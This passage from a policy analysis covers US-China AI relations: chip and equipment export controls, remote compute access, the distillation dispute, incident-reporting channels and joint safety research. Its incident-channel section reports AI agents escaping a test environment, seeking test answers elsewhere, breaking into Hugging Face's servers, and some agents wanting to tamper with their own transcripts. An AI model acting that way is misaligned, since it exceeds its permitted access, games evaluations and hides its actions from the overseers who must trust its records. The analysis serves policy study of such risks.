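### Chipmaking equipment and rare earths

Controls on equipment matter more in the long run because they affect how soon China can make its own advanced chips. In December 2024 BIS added controls on chipmaking machines, related software and high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI processors use. It also extended American jurisdiction to more goods made outside the United States (Covington, *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing*, 2024). In 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the MATCH Act, a bill that aims to align allied countries' controls with American ones.

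Chipmaking equipment is also awkward to trade, because a machine that China has bought will keep producing new chips for years even if the deal collapses. With chips, Washington can stop sales, and the ones already in China will gradually become outdated.

China's main response is its control of rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, motors and many electronic parts. In October 2025 it announced controls under which a company outside China could need a Chinese licence to export certain goods if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of their value, according to Mondaq's *PRC Announces New Export Controls On Rare Earth And Battery Materials* (2025). Beijing also signalled stricter reviews of exports for advanced chips and for AI with possible military uses.

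China's commerce ministry presented these measures partly as a reply to an American rule of 29 September 2025, which extended export restrictions to any company at least half owned by firms on certain restricted lists. After trade talks, both governments eased their restrictions. BIS suspended its ownership rule for a year, to 10 November 2026 (Swanson 2025, *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year*). The truce on rare earths runs until 10 January 2027, and China has suspended its curbs on gallium, germanium and antimony until November 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *China threatens 'countermeasures'*.

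This exchange is the best recent evidence that the two governments can trade one export control for another, but each gave up a measure that was only weeks old. China has also kept using export controls to apply pressure. On 5 August 2026 it tightened controls on exports of drones and drone parts to the United States in response to American restrictions on goods ranging from cotton to chips, according to Global Times' *China retaliates against latest US restrictions with a range of swift countermeasures* (2026).

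### Remote access to data centres

A Chinese company that can't import an advanced chip may still be able to rent one in another country. On 16 November 2026, BIS released a rule to close off much of this rental market, and the rule took effect three days later.

A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre gives, or will give, Chinese companies access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", an official measure of chip power. The same limit applies to Russia, Iran and other countries under an American arms embargo. Operators can't avoid the limit by spreading the work across linked sites. If an operator can't or won't say enough about its customers, BIS will presume that the supplier knew. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) says the rule also covers customers from other countries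 that rent the chips to train models for a Chinese company.

Press accounts differ on how much computing this allows. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* puts the limit at about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips, while The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts it at about 750 H100s or H200s. Both can be right, since a newer chip uses up more of the allowance. Either amount is small for a large AI company. The Chinese internet companies that each obtained 10,000 H200s have about thirteen times the allowance in those chips alone.

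The rule also applies to chips already in data centres. A centre that starts serving Chinese customers above the limit needs permission first, and centres already doing so have 90 days from the effective date, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. Systems that only recommend products or content are exempt, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Suppliers also need licences to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, where the US government fears that buyers will divert them to China, though shipments to American-owned companies can be exempt. Holland & Knight also list the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for pre-approved companies.

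The rule took effect on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. China's commerce ministry had already said that the rule went against understandings between the two leaders, threatened countermeasures and asked for consultation, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. This reaction was sharper than China's cool response to the licensed H200s, which may mean that Beijing values renting newer chips more than being allowed to buy older ones. It may also have been objecting to Washington's control of China's business in third countries.

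### Model access and the distillation dispute

*Distillation* means training one model on the outputs of another to copy its abilities. Developers often do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. The dispute is over whether Chinese companies have done it to American models on a huge scale without permission.

In February 2026, the American company Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to run 16 million exchanges with its Claude models (Defense One, 2026). That month, OpenAI told members of Congress that it had seen DeepSeek make similar attempts on OpenAI's models.

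The White House took up the complaint on 23 April in a memorandum by Michael Kratsios, director of its Office of Science and Technology Policy. He wrote that foreign entities "principally based in China" were using tens of thousands of accounts in "industrial-scale" campaigns to distil American models, and that the copies could lack the originals' safeguards. According to *White House accuses China of copying American AI models in 'industrial-scale' campaign* (Eadicicco, 2026), the administration promised to share intelligence with American companies and explore ways to punish those responsible. The memo named no companies, but on 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, issued an advisory naming DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI.

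China denied the charge both times. In April a foreign ministry spokesman called it groundless, according to The New Indian Express' *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models*. In September the commerce ministry said distillation was a neutral, common practice that American companies also used, and promised "resolute countermeasures" if Washington used it as a reason to suppress Chinese firms. Chen and Li (2026) add in the state-run Global Times article *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that the ministry had earlier accused American companies of distilling Chinese models.

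The two governments are partly arguing about different things. The September advisory accepted that distillation can be legitimate. The American complaint is mainly about fake accounts and evasion of the companies' rules, while China's reply defends distillation itself. An agreement that did not restrict distillation but required both governments to act against networks of fraudulent accounts might be easier to reach.

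It would still need better evidence. Most of the public record comes from the American companies that say they were the victims. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026), which favours sanctions, concedes that this record does not yet show how central distillation is to any particular Chinese lab. A bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced in April would require the government to investigate and publish a list of offenders.

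Washington can also restrict access to models directly. Chen and Li, citing the Financial Times, write that the US government used export controls to curb foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models for a time in 2026. An offer of access to American models would therefore depend on the continuing consent of both the government and the company.

### Model weights and researchers

In January 2025, the Biden administration created an export control specifically for model weights as part of its AI Diffusion Rule, but the Trump administration never enforced it and formally removed it in November 2026. American companies still keep the weights of their best models secret for commercial and security reasons. Many Chinese developers publish theirs, and Chen and Li report that nearly 200 American startups have asked Washington not to cut off access to Chinese open models. Weights thus move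 quite freely from China to the United States, but sharing the most advanced American weights in a joint project would require a company to give up its most valuable secret.

Researchers' knowledge is hard to control. American export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreign citizen inside the United States as an export to that person's country, so a Chinese engineer in California may need a licence to see a technical document. China has been cautious too. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Chinese authorities had advised leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States.

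The best-known legal bar on cooperation with China is in space research. The Wolf Amendment, which Congress has included in its annual spending laws since 2011, bars NASA from using federal money to work bilaterally with China or Chinese-owned companies. NASA can make an exception if it certifies to Congress in advance that the work poses no risk of passing sensitive technology or data to China and will not knowingly involve officials implicated in human rights abuses. It did so in 2023 so that American scientists could apply to study China's Moon samples.

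The amendment also covers the Office of Science and Technology Policy, where Kratsios wrote the distillation memo. When that office hosted Chinese officials in 2011, Congress's auditors found that it had broken the law, although the Justice Department argued that Congress couldn't restrict the president's diplomacy in this way. The amendment doesn't stop the Treasury from holding an AI dialogue. But the same annual bill funds the Commerce Department, which includes the government's AI testers, and Congress could extend the ban to them by adding a few words.

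The table sets out what an agreement would have to change for each flow. BIS could make several of the American changes by itself.

| Flow | What an agreement would have to change | Who could make the change |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Lasting American licences, on terms that don't raise fears of tampering, and Chinese import permits | BIS and Chinese regulators |
| Chipmaking equipment | Licences for particular machines, with matching decisions by allied suppliers | BIS and allied governments |
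| Remote access | A higher limit, or licences for named data centres and uses | BIS |
| Model access | Approved accounts for agreed purposes, and action against fraudulent ones | AI companies and both governments |
| Model weights | Terms for storing any shared weights and preventing copying | The companies that own them, and both governments |
| Researchers | Visas, technology licences and freedom to travel | Both governments, and Congress where spending law forbids the work |

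### What each side suspects

Chinese officials may see an American proposal for limits as a way to lock in the US lead, and Bessent has given them reason to. He told CNBC in May that keeping the lead was "of utmost importance", and he said elsewhere that the United States would put its own best practices and values into AI and "roll those out to the world". Fudan University's analysis describes this as a bid to write the rules for everyone. China's commerce ministry, responding to the distillation advisory, accused Washington of seeking a monopoly over computing power. Cutting both countries' compute by the same percentage would add to this suspicion, because the United States would keep its relative lead.

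American sceptics worry that China will use talks to get relief from export controls and then break its commitments. Harding (2026), in *Xi Comes to Washington*, a brief for the conservative Heritage Foundation, points to slow soybean purchases after the May summit as a sign that Beijing doesn't keep its promises. He advises Trump to reject any agreement that weakens controls on advanced chips or chipmaking equipment, and doubts that guardrails would change what China does if nobody can verify or enforce them. Secretary of State Marco Rubio has said it would be "dumb" to sell leading technology to a country that could reverse engineer it. Safety talks could also leak technology, because a detailed account of how a developer tests a model may reveal how the model works.

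Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November after admitting an affair with a businesswoman. According to The New York Times, American authorities believe Chinese intelligence had recruited her. China rejects the report. She had been an executive at a Singapore-based company that investigators were examining over suspected chip smuggling. Huang had been the industry's most prominent opponent of chip controls, and BIS released the remote-access rule within days of his departure. Rush Doshi, who handled China policy in the Biden White House, thinks the controversy drove the rule.

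### Washington, Taiwan and Beijing

Congress has mostly pushed for tighter controls. The House passed a bill on remote access in January 2026, and the Foreign Affairs Committee approved the distillation bill unanimously in April. A president can make a political commitment instead of a treaty, which would need a two-thirds Senate vote. But a political commitment would not let him lift controls that Congress had made mandatory, so each such law would leave him with less to offer China.

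The administration is also divided. Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China's access to AI chips* cites a Politico report that Bessent pushed the November rule through, although the Commerce Department issued it. Bessent also leads the AI dialogue with China, which could help him trade looser controls for concessions in the talks, but could equally persuade Beijing that the talks are another form of pressure.

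American companies also disagree about export controls. Nvidia lobbied to sell to China, while in May Anthropic published a report urging Washington to close the loopholes in its controls. Jefferies, an investment bank, forecast that the November rule might cost Nvidia between $44 billion and $62 billion in data-centre revenue next year, though Kress said demand elsewhere would make up for the loss.

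Taiwan complicates any bargain over chips because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes Nvidia's processors there. Trump has called arms sales to Taiwan "a very good negotiating chip" with China, and in early September a White House review was still holding up an arms package worth more than $14 billion. Harding wants to keep decisions about Taiwan out of any negotiation. If an AI deal included them, Beijing would have reason to ask for concessions on Taiwan, which it cares about more than H200s, and Congress would have another reason to oppose the deal. A crisis over Taiwan could also cut off the chips promised in the deal.

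Interests within China are harder to see from outside, but the H200 episode gives some idea of them. Internet companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance face growing demand for compute and had sought American chips. Domestic suppliers such as Huawei gain when those chips stay out. By blocking large-scale imports, the government accepted a shortage for internet companies so that domestic suppliers could grow. The longer it does this, the more companies and officials will have a stake in doing without American chips, even if Washington offers better terms.

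### Do controls make a deal more or less likely?

Supporters of controls argue that China will make concessions only if it has something to gain or lose. They credit the American lead with bringing Beijing into talks, and Bessent has said the same. *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* applies similar reasoning to distillation. It recommends authorizing but not requiring the president to impose sanctions, so that he can withhold them if Chinese labs stop distilling and make verifiable commitments.

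That argument supports controls only if Washington is willing to relax them in return for Chinese concessions, because China has no reason to make concessions if it expects no relief. Many American supporters of controls want to keep them whatever China does. Harding urges Trump to preserve American leverage and to refuse any deal that would give it up by relaxing chip controls. This is coherent if the aim is to stay ahead, but it leaves chip controls with little role in winning an agreement.

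Critics also argue that controls weaken the motive for a deal by pushing China to build its own supply of chips. Harding himself cites an estimate that China's AI industry will no longer be short of compute within 24 to 36 months. If that is right, relief from chip controls is worth more to Beijing now than it will be in 2029. The gap between American and Chinese models may already be small by some measures. Fudan University cites Stanford's finding that in March 2026 the best American model was 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one on Arena, a ranking based on users' preferences. American officials describe a much larger lead.

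The effect on trust is harder to judge. The November rule didn't stop Trump and Xi from meeting or discussing AI, so controls seem compatible with the talks and declarations the two governments have managed so far. But if a deal exchanged chips for limits on development, the commitment problem would also apply to the supply of chips. China would have to accept lasting limits in return for licences that BIS could withdraw within days. Delivering the chips in advance would reassure Beijing, but Washington couldn't take them back if China later broke the deal.

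## Incident channels and declarations of restraint

Washington and Beijing agreed in September to set up an incident channel but did not publish how it would work. On 10 November, Bessent said each country would use it to notify the other promptly of serious incidents involving its own models, according to the Azerbaijani news agency Report. The country whose company built the model would therefore have to raise an incident first, even if the country that suffered the damage noticed it sooner.

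An incident channel is mainly meant to stop one government from mistaking an accident for an attack. *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (Baptista and Chen, 2026) says that if an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network, either government might have only minutes to decide whether it was under attack. *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* (Al-Sayed, 2026) says that the 2022 US nuclear policy review leaves room for a nuclear response to some non-nuclear attacks, possibly including cyberattacks.

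Before a warning can help, a company has to tell its government what happened, and the government has to judge whether the incident is serious enough to pass on. An official then notifies the other government, which acknowledges the message and asks questions. Both governments then decide what to tell the public.

### From the company to its government

Al-Sayed's main objection to copying nuclear channels for AI is that a government can't pass on what its companies haven't reported. Private companies build the most advanced AI, whereas governments own their nuclear weapons and so usually know when something has gone wrong with one.

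Lee and Hedlin note in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that no US federal law specifically requires AI companies to tell the government about safety incidents. Some states have passed reporting laws, but federal bills have stalled. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which leading AI companies signed in September, commits them to finding and fixing safety problems but sets no deadline for telling a regulator. A new federal body, the Super Intelligence Force, is working on ways to report incidents, though it can't compel anyone to use them.

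China's government has more authority over its companies, but Lee and Hedlin describe oversight there as scattered among the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the industry and science ministries, the state planning commission and other agencies. A Chinese company might promptly report an incident to an agency with no instructions to tell the diplomats.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) identifies seven design choices, including who reports to whom, whether reporting is compulsory, whether reporters stay anonymous, and whether the system covers events that could have caused harm but didn't. Covering these near misses gives a government earlier warning but also many more reports to read. Penalties also affect reporting, because a company that expects a report to bring a fine will have its lawyers review it first. A government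 that gives its companies three days to report can't promise another government a warning within hours.

### Which events count

Experts have suggested different thresholds. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorized access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the two governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's trigger would produce far more notices than Chan's.

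Elmgren and Koh, researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, offer a fuller definition in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*. It covers any discrete event in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and requires an urgent, large-scale response. It excludes slow problems, such as a model that gradually becomes less reliable. It also excludes clearly hostile acts by a state, which they think other channels should handle.

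A threshold based on harm is hard to apply in the first hours of an incident, when nobody knows how much harm there will be. Officials could decide faster if the threshold depended on facts that a company can establish early, such as whether its system has escaped a test environment or entered a computer in the other country.

A high threshold leaves staff without practice, because they handle only disasters. Elmgren and Koh propose that staff exchange routine messages between emergencies. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, told VOA that some events should quickly reach both leaders, especially anything that affects nuclear command systems.

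### The call, the reply and the public statement

Elmgren and Koh suggest that the State Department run the American end with help from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests AI models. On the Chinese side, the foreign ministry could work with the CAC. Each pair would combine diplomats who can speak for the government with technical staff who understand the message. CAISI has a small budget, which Lee and Hedlin put at $15 million a year, compared with nearly $90 million for its British counterpart.

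The existing lines are too slow for AI incidents. Elmgren and Koh say the Defense Telephone Link between the two militaries requires 48 hours' notice to set up a call. A dedicated AI channel would need staff on duty at all hours who are allowed to send a first alert before the investigation is complete.

The first notice could be short, giving the time, the systems affected, whether the activity is continuing and what the developer has done to stop it. More technical detail would help the other side protect itself, but it might reveal an unpatched software flaw or how capable the model is. Triolo thinks the channel's durability will depend on how well the two governments protect such information.

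Even a detailed notice may not convince the recipient, because a government that had ordered an attack could send the same message as one that had suffered an accident. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, says it is unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. The best early evidence may be that the intrusion stops after the sender announces it has shut the system down. That would give the recipient some reason to believe that the sender wants to limit the damage, though not that the intrusion began by accident.

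Publicity can undermine an incident channel. If Beijing used a private warning to embarrass Washington, American officials would be slower to send the next one. The governments could agree to keep incidents private for a short period, but neither could rely on this because the company involved or its victim might publish first.

### If Hugging Face had been Chinese

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. The models escaped their test environment, looked elsewhere for answers to the test, and broke into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

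The dates in the table come mainly from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The right-hand column describes a hypothetical case in which an incident channel existed and the target was a similar company in China.

| Date in July | What happened | What the channel could have carried |
|---|---|---|
| 5–8 | OpenAI investigated an outage that its agents had caused, rebuilt the affected system and resumed testing | Nothing, since OpenAI's security team did not yet see the wider danger |
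| 11–13 | The agents broke into Hugging Face | A question from Beijing, if the victim had noticed |
| 16 | Hugging Face announced the intrusion | A question from Beijing, which Washington could not have answered |
| 19–20 | An alert led OpenAI to its agents' activity, which it then linked to Hugging Face | The first American notice, if OpenAI had told the government at once |
| 21 | OpenAI announced its role | Little that Beijing could not read in the news |

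Washington could thus have given notice no earlier than nine days after the break-in began, about a day before the news was public. For at least four days, from 16 to 20 July, Beijing could have known that AI agents had attacked a Chinese company while Washington did not know whose agents they were. American officials could have denied ordering an attack but could not have offered another explanation.

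One OpenAI team had seen an agent gain forbidden internet access in late May, but the people who handled the July outage didn't know how significant this was. A domestic rule on reporting near misses might have alerted the government to it. But it is hard to imagine Washington then telling Beijing, since nothing outside the company had yet been harmed.

An incident channel would have to carry technical details. Willison recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI asked Hugging Face on 20 July to cancel some login credentials it had found in its own investigation. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them, and OpenAI realized that the two companies were looking at the same incident. With a Chinese victim, this exchange might have passed through the CAC, two foreign ministries and CAISI, and a notice without technical details would not have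 shown that both sides were investigating the same incident.

This suggests that Bessent's design, in which each country reports on its own models, is incomplete. The victim's government also needs a way to ask, and CAISI needs a way to pass the question to every large American developer with enough detail for them to search their records. The victim may struggle to supply that detail quickly. Fortune (2026) reports that the agents took about 17,600 actions, most of which failed, during the attack. Hugging Face said the volume of evidence made the defenders' work harder.

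It is also unclear whether officials would have sent a notice. The break-in clearly meets Triolo's trigger of unauthorized access, but it probably falls short of Chan's standard of serious harm, and whether it meets Elmgren and Koh's requirement of an urgent, large-scale response is arguable. Officials also had no routine to follow. Geo News' *OpenAI AI models went rogue during testing, triggering 'unprecedented' breach* (2026) quotes the security executive Katie Moussouris, who said that developers and government evaluators could not contain such escapes or disclose them to the people affected.

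Good evidence that nobody had ordered the attack took even longer to appear. OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August, and the research groups METR and Redwood Research published an independent investigation the same day. ChinaTalk's *China on the Hugging Face Incident* notes that both reports came with Chinese translations, and that the newspaper of China's science ministry repeated their conclusion that no human had told the agents to attack. This is encouraging, but the newspaper had little reason to doubt that an incident between two American companies was an accident. METR also found that at least a fifth of the agents were interested in tampering with their own transcripts, so a suspicious government would have had grounds to question the records.

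### How much the channel should do

The IAPS researchers have made two related proposals. Elmgren and Koh propose a narrow, voluntary channel for sharing technical facts, without imposing obligations or arguing about blame. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose a standing body built around such a channel. The body would agree on definitions, share information routinely, set notification procedures and review incidents afterwards. A coordinating group would oversee subgroups that include technical officials, company representatives and cybersecurity specialists, while existing military talks would handle military AI in the physical world.

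The review function may be the most useful addition. After a case like Hugging Face, it would give both sides a scheduled time to work out why the warning came late, so they would not have to do so during the emergency.

Triolo has proposed a more ambitious "crisis management mechanism" in which the governments would also define red lines on AI-enabled cyber operations, biosecurity, autonomous military escalation, model theft and use by non-state actors. In a Brookings commentary, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) reply that this is more than the next phase of talks can achieve. They want regular exchanges between technical experts, with neither side making its own safety measures conditional on the other's. Red lines might come later, after the two sides have built some trust. MacCarthy and Schonander would also allow for urgent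 contact between meetings, but perhaps only as a commitment to reach out.

Part of this disagreement is now out of date, because MacCarthy and Schonander wrote in July and the governments had agreed to set up a channel by late September. Their caution about red lines still looks right, since neither government has published any. The two positions also conflict less than they seem to, because a channel can begin with exchanging facts and still need a modest shared list of events that require a call.

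### What made earlier channels last

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, messages between the leaders in Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive, so the two governments opened a hotline in 1963. It was a teletype link, because written messages were less likely to be mistranslated than a telephone call, and operators tested it constantly. During the Arab-Israeli war of 1967, President Lyndon Johnson used it to tell Moscow why American aircraft were flying towards the USS Liberty, an American ship that Israel had attacked. An AI channel would serve a similar purpose, but a government using it might not know what its AI system was doing or why, whereas Johnson knew where his aircraft were going and why.

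The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 dealt with lower-level dangers. American and Soviet ships and aircraft had been harassing one another at close range, sometimes colliding. The agreement required commanders to keep clear of the other side's formations, signal their intentions and not simulate attacks by aiming weapons. The navies met regularly to review complaints, and continued to do so when relations were much worse, including in the years after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Naval officers ran the process, its subject was narrow, and both navies wanted to keep their crews safe.

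A 1987 agreement between the same two countries set up the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in Washington and Moscow. The centres operate around the clock and send short notices in fixed formats, mostly to carry out arms control agreements. Staff therefore use the link routinely, but the amount of traffic depends on those agreements. When Russia suspended its participation in the New START nuclear treaty in 2023, it stopped sending the notices the treaty required but said it would continue to announce ballistic missile launches under an older agreement.

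The United States and China signed their own maritime agreement, the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, in 1998. It provided for meetings about safety at sea but did not set rules for encounters, which the two militaries added in 2014. China suspended the talks in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. They resumed in April 2024, after Biden and Xi agreed at Woodside to restore military contacts. The two militaries met in Hawaii in May 2026 and in Shanghai in November, when they reviewed how each side had followed the encounter rules and chose topics for 2027, according to Global Times.

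Godek and Elmgren take the maritime agreement as their model, though its record is mixed. It has survived for 28 years, but China suspended talks under it for 20 months when the risk of an accident was high. Beijing objects to American military patrols near its coast, so it may gain less than Washington does from making those patrols safer. If so, suspending the talks let Beijing show anger while giving up little. The Soviet navy had more to lose from ending the 1972 arrangement.

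Elmgren and Koh similarly argue that an AI channel is safest from political bargaining when both governments see roughly equal risk. For now, the publicly known accidents are mainly American. Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed that their models hacked real systems during testing. If most known accidents continue to be American, Washington would send most of the notices and Beijing would learn most from them. American officials might then lose interest in the channel unless Chinese companies began to report their own accidents.

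### Whether Beijing answers

China has a poor record of using hotlines in crises. Elmgren and Koh write that Beijing did not answer calls on its hotline with Washington after American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, or after a mid-air collision near Hainan Island in 2001. China also did not use the Defense Telephone Link during Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022 or the dispute over a Chinese balloon in 2023.

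In those confrontations, China believed that the United States had wronged it. Answering might have committed Chinese officials to a position before their leaders had chosen one, and silence was a form of protest. An AI accident caused by a private company might cause less tension, but if it damaged something important in China, China could see it in much the same way.

Some design choices would help with this, although better equipment won't solve it. Elmgren and Koh prefer civilian hosts because political shocks tend to disrupt military contacts first. Duty officers could have standing permission to acknowledge a message without discussing it. A written warning that an American system is out of control would be useful to Beijing even if nobody there replied, although Washington would not know how Beijing had understood it.

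Because the AI dialogue is part of the trade talks, the governments could also protect the channel from tariff disputes by keeping the duty officers in place even when either government cancels a meeting.

### What "humans decide" achieves

The Lima statement on nuclear weapons and the Shenzhen understanding, as Bessent describes it, both promise human control without defining it or providing for checks. MacCarthy and Schonander argue that in 2024 the two governments negotiated only how and when to announce a policy that each already wanted for its own reasons.

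Such a declaration can still be useful because it gives officers and officials a public commitment to cite when someone proposes to automate more of the process, and gives diplomats an agreed sentence from which to start more detailed talks. No official talks on the subject followed the Lima meeting, according to a New York Times report summarized by the Bulgarian outlet Actualno.

A government can also keep the promise while losing much of what makes human control valuable, for example if a president has a few minutes to act on an AI-written summary. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, argue that current AI could help cause a nuclear war by amplifying human blind spots, speeding up escalation and overwhelming leaders with information. According to the Times' report, some Chinese researchers share the concern, warning that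 commanders may trust automated assessments too much and that faster American decisions could leave rivals less time to react.

To make the promise testable, the governments would have to say which decisions it covers, including whether it covers judging that a radar signal is an attack. They would also have to say what the human must do. For example, they could require officers to check any warning against sensor data that no AI had filtered, and give them the authority to reject the system's advice. Each side could then show the other its written procedures and answer specific questions about them. This would fall well short of proving that either side keeps the promise, since neither is likely to open its nuclear command system to inspection.

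Rules about visible behaviour are easier to test. The 1972 naval agreement worked partly because a captain could see whether another ship was aiming its guns at him, though he couldn't have seen whether a human had decided to aim them. The two militaries could agree that uncrewed boats and aircraft will keep a set distance from crewed ones, and that a human operator will answer the radio when called. Either side could record a breach and raise it at the next maritime meeting. An answered call would become weaker evidence of a human operator as software got better at imitating one, but the distance rule would still work.

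Before the September summit, American and Chinese security experts proposed an AI hotline, a rule placing nuclear systems off limits, and human control over consequential cyberattacks, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis*. A country that finds an AI agent inside its nuclear network knows that the limit was breached, even if it can't tell who sent the agent. It can't similarly tell whether a human approved a cyberattack, because the damage looks the same either way.

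## Joint safety research and shared testing

Bessent said in November that he expected the two governments to exchange best practices on testing advanced models, which would be a mild form of joint safety research. In a stronger form, American and Chinese scientists would work together on the same problem, as American and British government testers did with OpenAI's o1 model in 2024. No such programme between the United States and China is publicly known. One obstacle is that making a rival's AI safer may also make it more useful. Another is that scientists who work together learn things about each other's laboratories that are unrelated to safety.

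### Locks for nuclear weapons

The United States has shared safety technology with a rival before. In the early 1960s, it gave the Soviet Union basic designs for *permissive action links* (PALs), coded locks that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorization, because an unauthorized Soviet detonation would have endangered both countries. Early PALs were also simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive information about the weapons, according to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025).

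China later asked for the same help and didn't get it. In 1982 Harold Agnew, a former director of the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, visited China's nuclear test site as a private citizen and brought home a request for PAL technology. Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, recounts that Energy Department officials refused because, they said, the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty didn't allow it. Agnew thought this very short-sighted. The legal argument also looks weak. The treaty forbids giving anyone nuclear weapons and helping countries without them to build them, but China had tested its own bomb in 1964 and was asking for technology to prevent unauthorized use.

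RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) draws on the Soviet case and concludes that the United States may again want to keep competitors safer in its own interest. But it warns against advancing China's AI capabilities in the process, and suggests that discussing risk management protocols or incident reporting may be safer than discussing technical matters.

The caution is reasonable because a PAL is a separate part that doesn't make a bomb more powerful, whereas many AI safety methods are part of how developers train the model. For example, developers commonly train models on people's ratings of their answers, which makes the models less likely to produce harmful answers but also better at doing what users ask.

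### Which research is risky to share

Bucknall and colleagues consider four risks of working with a rival on AI safety. The work could advance dangerous capabilities in general, or it could help the rival catch up. It could expose other national secrets, such as weaknesses in computer networks, which researchers need to understand to judge how well an AI could attack those networks. It could also let a hostile participant do harm, perhaps by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

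The table gives Bucknall and colleagues' ratings for four areas of research.

| Area | Advancing dangerous capabilities | Helping the rival catch up | Exposing secrets | Enabling harmful action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols and best practices | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification methods | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
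| Shared infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

Protocols are the safest area for cooperation because they mostly contain what both sides already know. The two countries could agree on what counts as an AI incident, or on general standards for protecting model weights, without describing their own security systems. The main risk is political, since governments and companies have sometimes used standard-setting to favour their own interests. Protocols may also be less useful than most other areas of cooperation, because neither side would learn much from them.

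Joint research on verification, such as ways to confirm how much compute a training run used, can be limited to facts both sides have agreed to disclose. The research becomes riskier if engineers need to know how the other side's chips work, or if one side plants a flaw that would later let it fake compliance. Publishing the code and paying outsiders to find flaws would make this sabotage harder.

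Evaluations are more delicate because a good tester tries to get the best performance out of a model. Researchers found that telling models to "think step by step" improved their results on many tasks, so a testing technique like this can also help build a better model. Tests for biological or cyber weapons need experts who can recognize a dangerous answer, and those experts may reveal what they know. A precise score for a dangerous ability also lets anyone who wants that ability measure their progress.

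Shared infrastructure means computing clusters and software for safety research. A cluster that can run large safety experiments can also train a harmful model, though sharing it might make it easier for each side to notice what the other is doing. General testing software carries much less risk, and some of it is already public, including Inspect, which the British government's AI safety institute developed.

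Bucknall and colleagues conclude that cooperation is easier on verification and protocols than on evaluations and infrastructure, but they don't advise against the harder two. They rated the areas using their own judgement and didn't set out to compare the benefits of work in each.

The governments seem to be starting with one of the harder areas, since Bessent expects an exchange on testing. Chinese experts are interested in testing too. In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a collection from Tsinghua University in Beijing, Xiao Qian calls for joint discussions on AI evaluation and safety testing. Her colleague Sun Chenghao sees more room for joint risk assessment in civilian fields than in military ones, where he would build on agreed principles before attempting technical cooperation.

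Some parts of testing are much less sensitive than others. Test questions that appear in a model's training data make its score misleadingly high, and researchers in both countries could work on detecting this without discussing weapons. They could also compare ways of testing the systems that supervise AI agents, which Bucknall and colleagues think carries less risk than testing the agents themselves.

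### Is a safer rival worth a more capable one?

Matt Sheehan, a China specialist at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, accepts that some safety techniques will also make a rival's models more capable. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026), he imagines a technique that makes a model 25% safer and 2% more capable, and argues that Americans would probably want even their adversaries to adopt it.

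One way to test this is to use the invented race from the earlier worked example, in which the winner gets 100, the loser gets 10, the leader has a 70% chance of winning and the risk of disaster is 20%. Suppose each country's programme accounts for half of that risk, and "25% safer" means a programme's risk falls by a quarter.

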